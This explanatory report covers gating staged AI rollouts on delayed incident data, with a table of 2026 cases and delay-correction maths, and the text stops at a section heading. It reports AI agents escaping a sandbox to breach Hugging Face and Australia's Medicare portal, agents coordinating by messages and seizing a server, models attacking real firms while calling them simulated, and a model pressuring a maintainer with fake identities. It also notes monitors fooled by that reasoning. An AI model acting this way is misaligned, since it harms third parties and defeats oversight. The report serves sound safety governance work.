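# Using delayed incident-rate data to gate staged rollouts of AI systems

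## Staged rollouts, incident rates and reporting delay

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to successively larger groups or volumes of use and decides before each expansion whether to continue. AI developers commonly release models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages) this way. Much of the evidence on whether a system is failing comes from incident reports, which arrive late because someone has to notice a failure, establish that it was one, judge how bad it was and write it down. If a developer finds almost no incidents in last week's data, the system may be safe, or people may not have caught last week's failures yet.

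As Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, public-health agencies have long had to act on case counts distorted by reporting delays, and many of the methods for handling delayed incident data come from public health.

### The stages and the gates

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, partly to limit misuse. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, now recommends phased releases as general practice. A typical rollout starts with the developer's own staff, then expands to vetted outside testers, a small share of ordinary traffic, and finally general release.

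GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, went through a similar process. OpenAI rolled it out internally weeks before launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to give a small group of "alpha testers" access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first. According to Fortune (2026), this group included the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme. The model itself went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

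Software engineers are most familiar with the stage that uses a small share of traffic, which they call a canary release. *Model Migration Process*, an internal guide from the programming-tools company GitLab, describes moving a product feature to a new AI model by switching the model on for a small percentage of users, monitoring its performance, gradually raising the percentage, and switching it off if problems appear. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, also lists limits on the tools an agent may use, the number of tool calls, the data it may access, its running time and its budget. Limiting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises documents, but an agent that can spend money probably needs some of the other limits.

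A gate between two stages is a rule, set in advance, for what evidence permits the next stage and what evidence forces a pause. Developers have good reason to set it early, since a team facing a launch date can convince itself of almost any interpretation of a few incidents. A gate can use several kinds of evidence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, pairs each increase in use with automated acceptance criteria and with triggers for rolling back, such as alerts about leaked data or an unusual pattern in the tools the agent calls.

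At a gate the developer can *expand* (move to the next stage), *hold* (keep the system at its present scale while evidence accumulates), *pause* (suspend use for some or all users while it investigates, intending to resume) or *roll back* (withdraw the release or return users to an earlier version). In November 2026 Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Both are holds here, despite the word "paused", because they delay wider access without cutting off existing users.

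The same announcement included a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on future models. Software engineers often call a fixed wait at one stage before the next decision "soak time" or "bake time".

Developers can also restrict a model without withdrawing it entirely. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to dangerous models already in use, suggests blocking particular users, limiting how often people can call the model, removing features or prohibiting high-stakes applications. These measures only work while the developer controls access. Once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy can keep running it, which is why the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* advises developers of frontier models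 to go through a closed stage first. Rolling back an agent also doesn't undo its past actions, such as emails it has sent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* notes that restoring the old configuration does not reverse irreversible effects outside the system.

### Why incidents matter when tests come first

Developers need gates after release because they cannot fully trust the tests they run beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why tests fall short. Methods for assessing risk are immature, and the range of uses is too broad to cover. Some failures arise only when a model interacts with other systems, other organisations or inventive abusers. A sufficiently deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Users also extend models after release, for instance by connecting them to outside tools, so the system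 in use is no longer quite the one the developer tested. In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved during limited internal use in ways its tests had not captured (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

Tests before release are also often too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a harm occurs 40 times in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would miss it about two times in three, even if those tasks were a perfectly representative sample of real use. Few developers can afford tests large enough to measure rates this low, particularly when people must check the results. Real use provides enough tasks, but failures there can cause real harm.

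### Incident, exposure, rate and limit

An incident is an event in which the system caused, or came close to causing, a harm of a kind defined in advance. Not all definitions include near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use: the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harms, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred. A practical reason to include near misses in a gate is that they are usually more frequent than the harms they resemble, and a developer can learn very little about a rate from one or two events.

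The developer also has to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but it would make an incident rate too low. If the developer measures use in tasks, ten tasks that went wrong through the same bug should count as ten incidents.

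Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, counted in tasks, sessions, users or miles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The choice of unit matters because a count of tasks treats an agent that works for ten hours the same as one that works for ten seconds, although the first has more opportunities to do damage.

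The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure in which they occurred, and the limit is the highest incident rate at which the gate allows expansion. Suppose the limit is 20 incidents per million tasks and a system has had eight incidents. If they came from 200,000 tasks, the rate is 40 per million and the system fails. If they came from 800,000 tasks, the rate is 10 per million and it passes. The count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the system meets the limit. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the phrase "the denominator defines the question". Each expansion in a staged rollout increases exposure and gives the system more chances to fail, so the count can rise even if reliability has not changed.

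A raw count also depends on how readily people notice and report incidents. Mengesha and colleagues separate three influences: the propensity to report, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per unit of use. A gate is meant to track the last of these. Dividing by exposure removes the effect of scale but not the effect of reporting, including its timing.

### The steps of the delay

The reporting delay is the time between when an incident occurs and when it appears in the data the decision-maker uses. It is the sum of several shorter delays with different causes.

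1. **Occurrence.** The clock starts when the incident happens, and even this moment can be hard to fix. An agent might corrupt a file on Monday that nobody opens until the end of the month. The European Commission's reporting template asks separately for an incident's start, its end and its detection, though Sidhu and colleagues observe that it does not formally define them.
2. **Detection.** Somebody or something has to notice. Providers run fast automated filters on a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers on the interactions those filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs, so the method that catches an incident affects how soon it surfaces. Automation also misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.
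3. **Confirmation and severity rating.** Reviewers separate real incidents from false alarms and rate how serious they are. A flood of alerts makes for a long queue. A developer in a hurry can look at the alerts themselves, in which case it is using a proxy signal, a quickly available measure that stands in for confirmed incidents.
4. **Internal report.** The confirmed incident enters the records from which the developer calculates its rate. For the developer's own gate, the reporting delay ends here.
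5. **Outside disclosure.** Regulators, customers and the public learn of the incident later still, if they learn of it at all. The AI Act sets deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days for notifying authorities of a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company cannot give notice of something it has not found, so such deadlines do little about the time lost before detection.

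The length of the delay depends on who is deciding. A regulator who relies on disclosures sees older data than the developer does, and anyone who relies on press reports may see data that is older still. Abraham and colleagues write that report dates in AI incident data can trail the events by days to months. GitLab allows one to two weeks for a simple model change, including testing and staged rollout. That pace suits faults that show up immediately in performance data, but a harm that takes a month to surface could easily appear only after the rollout has passed every gate.

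### Late reports and missing ones

Recent periods appear to have had fewer incidents than they did, because some reports have not arrived yet. Completeness is the share of a period's incidents that have reached the data so far, and it rises as the period ages. Statisticians call the temporary absence of the remaining incidents right truncation. On a chart with time running left to right, the gap is at the right-hand edge. The missing incidents form the backlog.

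Reporting delays follow a pattern. If reports for past weeks were typically 40% complete after a certain time, reports for a new week of the same age are probably about 40% complete too. A developer can use this to make a nowcast, an estimate of how many incidents have already occurred, including those not yet reported. The developer can also calculate the effective exposure, the amount of use that the reports received so far cover, by multiplying each period's exposure by its completeness and summing the results.

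Waiting longer does not help with incidents that are never reported. Some harms are too diffuse for a provider to detect, and Sidhu and colleagues note that detection then depends on whether the affected people complain. The problem is worse for public databases. *The Agent Incident Registry* samples what people choose to disclose, so its counts reflect who publishes, and it disclaims any estimate of how often incidents occur. If a database contains no incidents of some kind, Abraham and colleagues would treat that only as "absence of evidence".

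Reporting delay and underreporting need different remedies. If a quarter of incidents are never reported, the developer of a system with a true rate of 40 incidents per million will observe only 30 per million, however long they wait. Correcting for delay will also give 30. To estimate the missing quarter, the developer needs evidence from outside the reporting channel, such as human checks of a random sample of finished tasks.

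### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer deploys an AI agent on 100,000 tasks in week 1 and plans to double the volume each week, reaching 800,000 in week 4. At the end of each week, the developer decides whether to continue the rollout. Its limit is 20 incidents per million tasks. The agent's true rate, which the developer does not know, is 40 per million.

| Week | Tasks | Expected incidents at the true rate (40 per million) | Expected incidents at the limit (20 per million) |
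|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 32 | 16 |

"Expected" means the average over many hypothetical repetitions, so the actual number of incidents in week 1 could be one or seven. If incidents occur independently, there is about a 24% chance of two or fewer, in which case week 1 would look no worse than a week exactly at the limit.

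Reports of each week's incidents come in on a fixed schedule:

| When the developer looks | Completeness |
|---|---|
| End of the same week | 10% |
| One week later | 40% |
| Two weeks later | 70% |
| Three weeks later | 90% |
| Four weeks later | 100% |

The invented case assumes that the agent stays the same throughout, that its users in week 4 resemble those in week 1, that every incident is eventually reported, and that delays do not lengthen as volume grows. The developer knows its limit and how many tasks the agent has run, and it can estimate the pattern of reporting delays from older incidents. It must infer everything else from the reports received by the day of the decision.

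## How long AI incidents take to be found and disclosed

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and some published the dates when they found out. In most cases the developer took weeks or months to learn of the incident and then less time to tell anyone.

### Dated cases from 2026

The numbers in brackets are days since the incident began. Where only the month is public, the brackets give the range of possible values. "Late July" means 21 to 31 July. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited below.

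| Case | Occurrence | Detection by the developer | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 21 July (10) |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August (44–74) | 10 September (84) | 23 September (97) |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's Claude models | Earliest in April | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July (88–117) | 30 July (91–120) |
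| Fourth Claude breach | January | August (182–242) | — | After 31 August (at least 213) |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Late July (51–91) | — | 18 September (110–140) |
| Meta model breaches a company | May | Late July (51–91) | — | 5 August (66–96) |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | — | — | 9 October (83) |
| Unidentified agents try to hack a Canadian government site | 28 May and 9 June | — | 28 September (123 and 111) | 28 September (123 and 111) |

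In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face reported detecting the intrusion "earlier this week", which means two to four days after it began. It did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

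OpenAI discovered its involvement in the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating a separate attack. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, where agents were attacking the company's own infrastructure. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials the next day, and OpenAI (2026) announced the link on 21 July. Without the second attack, OpenAI might have learned of the first only from Hugging Face, which had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

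The Medicare case took far longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching health spending got past the access controls on a portal that publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI discovered the breach through a review of model behaviour that it began after the July attack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the company became aware in August and told Australian authorities on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Both companies and governments can lose time between discovery and disclosure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian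 Medicare Portal, Says Report* says that OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox and that the agency that received it took another five days to alert the national cyber security centre.

Anthropic found its breaches by reviewing records of 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified all three incidents by the following day. The models had been asked to break into a fictional company's computers and told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left access open, and they attacked real organisations instead. This happened in six runs, or about 43 per million. On 22 July, before the review began, the same runs would have given a rate of zero.

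The review also missed an incident because, as Anthropic explained in a later assessment, its first scan had skipped a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

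All four had happened in exercises built by one testing firm, Irregular, which also tested models for other developers. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported Irregular's statement that breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were part of the same issue, and that Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic, however, says that it notified Irregular on 27 July. Both could be true if Irregular then warned the other companies, but neither account confirms this. Constantin also places the breaches in May, which fits Google's account but not Anthropic's dates of January and April, so the May date for Meta is less certain. OpenAI's breach in Irregular's tests appears to be separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the models had to break out of an environment with no direct internet access. The OpenAI breach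 in Irregular's tests has no row in the table because its dates are not public.

The companies took different amounts of time to go public after that shared warning. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, while Google confirmed its own on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. In the false police tip case, also from that timeline, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives.

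These delays are very long compared with the four-week rollout in the invented example. Except for the Hugging Face intrusion, every case in the table with a known detection date took the developer more than six weeks to find.

### Which cases the table leaves out

The attributed cases all seem to have started in tests or exercises, not with a customer using a released product. The breaches at Hugging Face and those involving Anthropic, Google and Meta began in security tests. OpenAI has said the Medicare breach began in an internal evaluation. The police tip came from an assigned exercise, although the website and the murder case were real.

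These figures come from tests, so they may overstate or understate how long incidents take to find during a rollout. A developer normally keeps full transcripts of its own tests and can search them months later, as Anthropic did. It may hold much less data on customers' use. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns and that the businesses deploying a model may not be able to monitor everything users put into it. Incidents in use could therefore take longer to find. But released products have safeguards that the test runs lacked, and these could catch incidents sooner. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic believes its own would have blocked what its models did. Customers also complain when something goes wrong, which nobody was there to do during the tests.

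Some known incidents have no usable date of occurrence. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malware. Anthropic published its findings on 23 October, but the Associated Press says only that the incident happened in the summer. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Claude got around a paywall to reach voter counts for the US state of Georgia, but does not say when.

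The same article shows the risk of taking disclosure dates from the press. Based on Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, it describes the four breaches in the company's tests as previously undisclosed. Anthropic had already published three of them in July and the fourth in its later assessment, so dating the incidents from that article would overstate the delay.

Undiscovered cases are a bigger problem, because a list of disclosed incidents is itself right-truncated. An incident that happened on 1 August appears in a table that closes on 9 October only if it became public within 69 days, and most of the cases above took longer than that. The table therefore includes recent incidents only if they surfaced quickly, so a simple average of the listed delays would be too short. The table also doesn't show how many older incidents remain undiscovered. If Anthropic had stopped after its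 first scan, its list of three incidents would have looked complete.

### What lengthens each step

The longest delays came before anyone at the developer knew there was anything to investigate. Anthropic had the transcripts of its earliest breaches from the day they happened, and it concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

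OpenAI had warnings, but the people who saw them did not recognise what they meant. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another on the package server and that some had broken the rules by accessing the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to the same security evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were accessing the internet again.

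By this report's definition of an incident, which includes near misses, OpenAI had at least three to record before the Hugging Face intrusion began, the earliest 46 days before. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time", and it accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now writing severity levels that determine when staff must escalate such behaviour, and specifying who can decide to stop it. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries formally monitor near misses as part of detection, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

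Several developers started looking only after another firm's announcement. Hugging Face's notice came out on 16 July and OpenAI's on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, Irregular sent warnings in late July, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August during a wider review. So the breaches from January, April, May and June all came to light between 24 July and 31 August.

The January breach took longer to find than the April ones mainly because it happened earlier and the same burst of searching found them all. The gaps in the table measure how long each breach had been in the records by the summer of 2026. They are poor evidence of a stable reporting pattern, which a developer needs to predict future delays and estimate completeness. The pattern has probably also changed since then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended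 its offline monitoring, which reviews stored records, to most other internal use of its advanced agents.

More monitoring does not guarantee quick detection. Anthropic tried new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the transcripts of the breaches. The monitors would have missed the most worrying breach, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

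A detected incident can't be added to a developer's count until someone establishes whose model caused it. Hugging Face described the attack in detail on 16 July but could not name the model. On 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared notes and found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Each had held part of the evidence, but OpenAI could not use its part until it knew what to look for. In the Canadian case, the source is still unconfirmed. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported on 28 September that it had found signs of crude hacking attempts on the site of Library and Archives Canada. The attempts resembled activity Transluce had already linked to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them to the company, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. If the agents were OpenAI's, its incident count for the spring is too low. If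 they were not, the incident is missing from someone else's count.

Telling those affected is usually the shortest step, though it depends on finding the right person. Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying the breaches and was still trying to reach one of the three organisations when it published. The Medicare notice reached Services Australia, the agency responsible, but took more than a week to get from there to the prime minister's office.

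The 2026 cases offer little direct evidence on whether legal review delays publication. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers, and security experts to assist them, but still went public a day after linking its agents to Hugging Face. Google went public about seven weeks after Irregular says it warned developers, and the press accounts do not explain the wait. Legal review may have caused it, but so may a decision that the matter didn't need publicising, or the time it took to establish what happened.

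Companies have a legitimate reason to wait before disclosing an incident, because early accounts can be wrong or incomplete. In July Anthropic described its breaches as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend), partly because Claude had kept saying that the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, after rerunning the models from points within the transcripts. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it blamed its earlier error partly on its wish to disclose quickly. OpenAI also added to its account a week after its first announcement, reporting that agents had used exposed credentials on four accounts at other services. Such corrections add a further delay for a gate that treats severe incidents differently from minor ones,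 because an incident may enter the data on time with the wrong severity and be corrected only weeks later.

### Reporting deadlines and when their clocks start

Governments have begun to set time limits for reporting AI incidents. The limits below apply to reports made to authorities, and these reports may not become public.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
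| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The provider or, in some cases, the business using the system becomes aware of the incident | With the duties on high-risk systems, now December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | August 2025, for developers that sign |
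| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | January 2027 |

Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the EU had moved the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which appears to postpone the reporting deadlines too. Until then, the more relevant European text for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic is the code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches is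 the most applicable to the events of 2026.

The version of New York's law that the legislature first passed tied reporting to very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version instead uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident", as Sidhu and colleagues explain. The governor's office gave the 72-hour reporting limit when it announced the act in December 2025, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the act's start date as 1 January 2027.

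California's narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the cases in the table, and on a plain reading none of them would meet the definition. The companies mostly decided for themselves when to disclose.

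OpenAI has also adopted its own framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and disclosed six incidents under it in September, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Its reported targets of six and twelve business days equal about eight to ten and sixteen to eighteen calendar days, respectively.

### Why these clocks do not limit the whole delay

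The total delay from an incident to its notice is *A* + *N*, where *A* is the time from occurrence to awareness and *N* is the time from awareness to notice. A 15-day deadline that starts at awareness limits *N* to 15 days but does not limit *A*.

Suppose such a deadline had applied to the January breach by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August. *A* was between 182 and 242 days. Anthropic could have given notice 15 days after finding the breach, 197 to 257 days after it happened, and still met the deadline.

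In the Medicare case, the total delay is known. OpenAI notified the Australian government after 84 days, but whether it would have met a 15-day deadline depends on when it became aware of the incident. If it had become aware on 26 August, *A* would be 69 days and *N* 15, and it would have met the deadline. If it had become aware on 1 August, *N* would be 40 days and it would have missed the deadline by 25.

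It can also be hard to say when the reporting period starts, because people within a company may know different things. OpenAI's responders had traced the network scanning to agents in a security evaluation by 27 June. If that counted as the company being aware of a reportable problem, a 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, during the Hugging Face intrusion. If awareness required someone to connect OpenAI's models to the intrusion, the period started on 20 July. RAISE refers to *determining* that an incident occurred, which arguably allows a later start than California's wording, because a team can discover something odd and take weeks to determine what it was.

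A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives it little reason to search its records. Searching costs money, and each incident found creates a duty to report that the company could have avoided by not looking. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that RAISE gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards for handling conflicts of interest. In 2026, Anthropic searched without being told to and disclosed a fourth breach that no outsider is known to have been pursuing, which is some evidence that companies will sometimes search anyway. But the Hugging Face intrusion was front-page news at the time, and there is less reason to expect the same diligence in a year when incidents get less attention.

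A rule could limit *A* indirectly by requiring developers to look for incidents. If a developer had to start reviewing each week's records within 30 days of the week's end, and the review took five days, it would find any incident the review could recognise within about six weeks, because an incident could wait up to seven days for the week to end, 30 for the review to start and five for it to finish. The limit would not hold for incidents the reviewers failed to recognise, or for harm that left no trace in the records. Anthropic's first scan, for example, was thorough by the standards of the time and still missed a breach.

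Developers can adopt such a schedule for their own gates without waiting for a law. The detection date is the useful column in the table of cases for this purpose, but companies publish it less precisely than any other. Two of the eight cases have no detection date, and four have only a month or part of one. A developer that recorded when every incident occurred and when it was detected, however minor the incident, would soon understand its own delays better than it could from the public record.

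## Why the latest incident rate is too low, and how to correct it

A developer that records when each incident occurred and when its report arrived can calculate how much the delay lowers the measured incident rate and correct much of the error. The invented example is useful here because it includes the true rate, which a real developer never has.

### The invented example at the end of week 4

By the end of week 4 the AI agent has carried out 1.5 million tasks. At its true rate of 40 incidents per million, it has caused 60 incidents on average, and the developer has heard about fewer than a third of them.

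| Week | Tasks | Average incidents so far | Completeness | Average reports so far | Reports per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 4 | 90% | 3.6 | 36 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 8 | 70% | 5.6 | 28 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 16 | 40% | 6.4 | 16 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 32 | 10% | 3.2 | 4 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 60 | 31% | 18.8 | 12.5 |

With about 19 reports over 1.5 million tasks, the developer calculates a rate of roughly 12.5 incidents per million tasks. The limit is 20 per million, so the gate would let the rollout continue, although the agent's true rate is 40 per million. The other 41 or so incidents are still in the backlog.

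Putting a margin of error around the rate doesn't help, because it allows for chance variation in the number of incidents but not for reports that haven't arrived yet. If the developer treats 19 reports as the full count, the usual 95% interval (a range that should contain the true rate 95 times in 100) runs from 7.6 to 19.8 per million, entirely below the limit.

The last column of the table is also easy to misread. The agent didn't change over the four weeks, but reports per million tasks fall from 36 in week 1 to 4 in week 4 because the later weeks have had less time for their reports to come in. A developer that shipped a fix in week 2 could easily credit the fix with this decline. The same false decline appears in any database that takes in late reports. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) studied a database of armed conflict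 and protest that adds new events every week. The week of 17 June 2024 had 445 events in the copy downloaded on 30 June and 870 in the copy from 24 December.

If the developer counted again a week later, still looking only at the first 1.5 million tasks, it would have about 35 reports, or 23.5 per million, which is over the limit. After four weeks it would have all 60. But if the rollout doubles again in week 5, to 1.6 million tasks that week, the overall rate at the end of the week is only 13.4 per million, because the new tasks count immediately but most of their incidents are reported weeks later.

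### How growth hides incidents

The size of the error depends on the delay and on how fast exposure is growing. Suppose the total number of tasks so far grows exponentially at rate *g*, so that it multiplies by exp(*g*) every week, where exp(*g*) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power *g*. Suppose also that every report arrives exactly *D* weeks after its incident. Today's reports then cover all the incidents up to *D* weeks ago, when the total number of tasks was smaller by a factor of exp(−*gD*). The number of reports is the true rate times that smaller total. The developer divides it by today's total, and gets

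reports ÷ exposure = true rate × exp(−*gD*)

If the total doubles every week and the delay is always three weeks, the total three weeks ago was an eighth of what it is now. The factor is therefore 1/8, and a true rate of 40 per million appears as 5 per million.

Real delays vary from one incident to the next. Averaging the factor over all incidents gives the general result:

reports ÷ exposure = true rate × E[exp(−*gD*)]

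Here E[…] is the average over the distribution of delays. In the invented example, 10% of incidents reach the data by the end of the week they occur, 30% one week later, 30% two weeks later, 20% three weeks later and 10% four weeks later. Weekly doubling multiplies these shares by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the products add up to 0.36. The formula assumes that growth has continued for a long time. A rollout in its fourth week has no older weeks with complete reports to pull the rate up, so its factor is lower, at 0.31.

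If the agent's volume kept doubling, the developer's uncorrected rate would be 4 per million at the end of week 1, then 8, 10.9, 12.5 and 13.4 at the end of the next four weeks. It would level off at about 14 and never reach the limit of 20. An agent's uncorrected rate would settle above 20 only if its true rate were above 56 per million, nearly three times the limit.

Slower growth reduces the error. The table gives the fraction of the true rate that the developer would see in the long run.

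| Exposure doubles every | Every report exactly three weeks late | Exponential delays averaging three weeks | Delays in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Two weeks | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Four weeks | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Never (steady use) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the volume in the invented example had doubled every two weeks, the uncorrected rate would have settled at about 22 per million, just over the limit. So whether this gate flags the agent depends partly on how fast the developer expands the rollout.

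When delays are "exponential", an unreported incident has the same chance of being reported each day, however long it has already waited. Exponential delays distort the rate less than a fixed delay with the same average, because some reports arrive almost immediately and reflect recent tasks. A developer that knows only its average delay can't calculate the correction factor, but it can calculate the worst case by assuming that the delay is fixed.

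The effect of a delay on the measured rate depends on how many times use doubles during it. A three-week delay is short for a product with steady use but very long for one whose use doubles weekly. In nearly all the 2026 cases with known detection dates, the developer took more than six weeks to find the incident. If use doubles weekly, a fixed six-week delay makes the measured rate 1/64 of the true rate, so a true rate of 40 per million would appear as about 0.6 per million.

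Epidemiologists know this bias from early estimates of how deadly a new disease is. The usual measure, the case fatality ratio, divides deaths by confirmed cases. While an epidemic is growing, many patients have only recently fallen ill and some of them will still die, so the ratio is too low. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, derived the same factor as above, with cases in place of tasks and the time from first symptoms to death as the delay. If the delays are exponentially distributed, the factor simplifies to 1/(1 + *gT*), where *T* is the average delay.

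Nishiura and colleagues tested the correction on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. With only a few weeks of data, up to 27 March, they estimated a fatality ratio of 18.1% (95% interval 10.5% to 28.1%), close to the 17.2% at the end of the outbreak. The estimates for the very first days were too high, though. The test was also somewhat easier than estimating the ratio during the outbreak, because they took the average time to death, 35.9 days, from published research, and nobody could have been sure of that figure in the first weeks.

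Uncertainty about the delay matters more when more of the cases are recent, as Nishiura and colleagues' estimates for the 2009 swine flu pandemic show. The United States had two deaths among 399 confirmed cases by 1 May, a ratio of 0.50%, and correcting for the delay between illness and death raised it to 1.23%. Canada had four deaths among 2,978 cases by 10 June, and its ratio rose only from 0.13% to 0.18%, because a smaller share of its patients had fallen ill recently. Other plausible delays gave estimates from 0.81% to 4.48% for the United States, but only from 0.16% to 0.22% for Canada. A rollout that doubles every week resembles the American data because most of its exposure is recent, so its corrected rate depends heavily on getting the delays right.

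### Dividing by effective exposure

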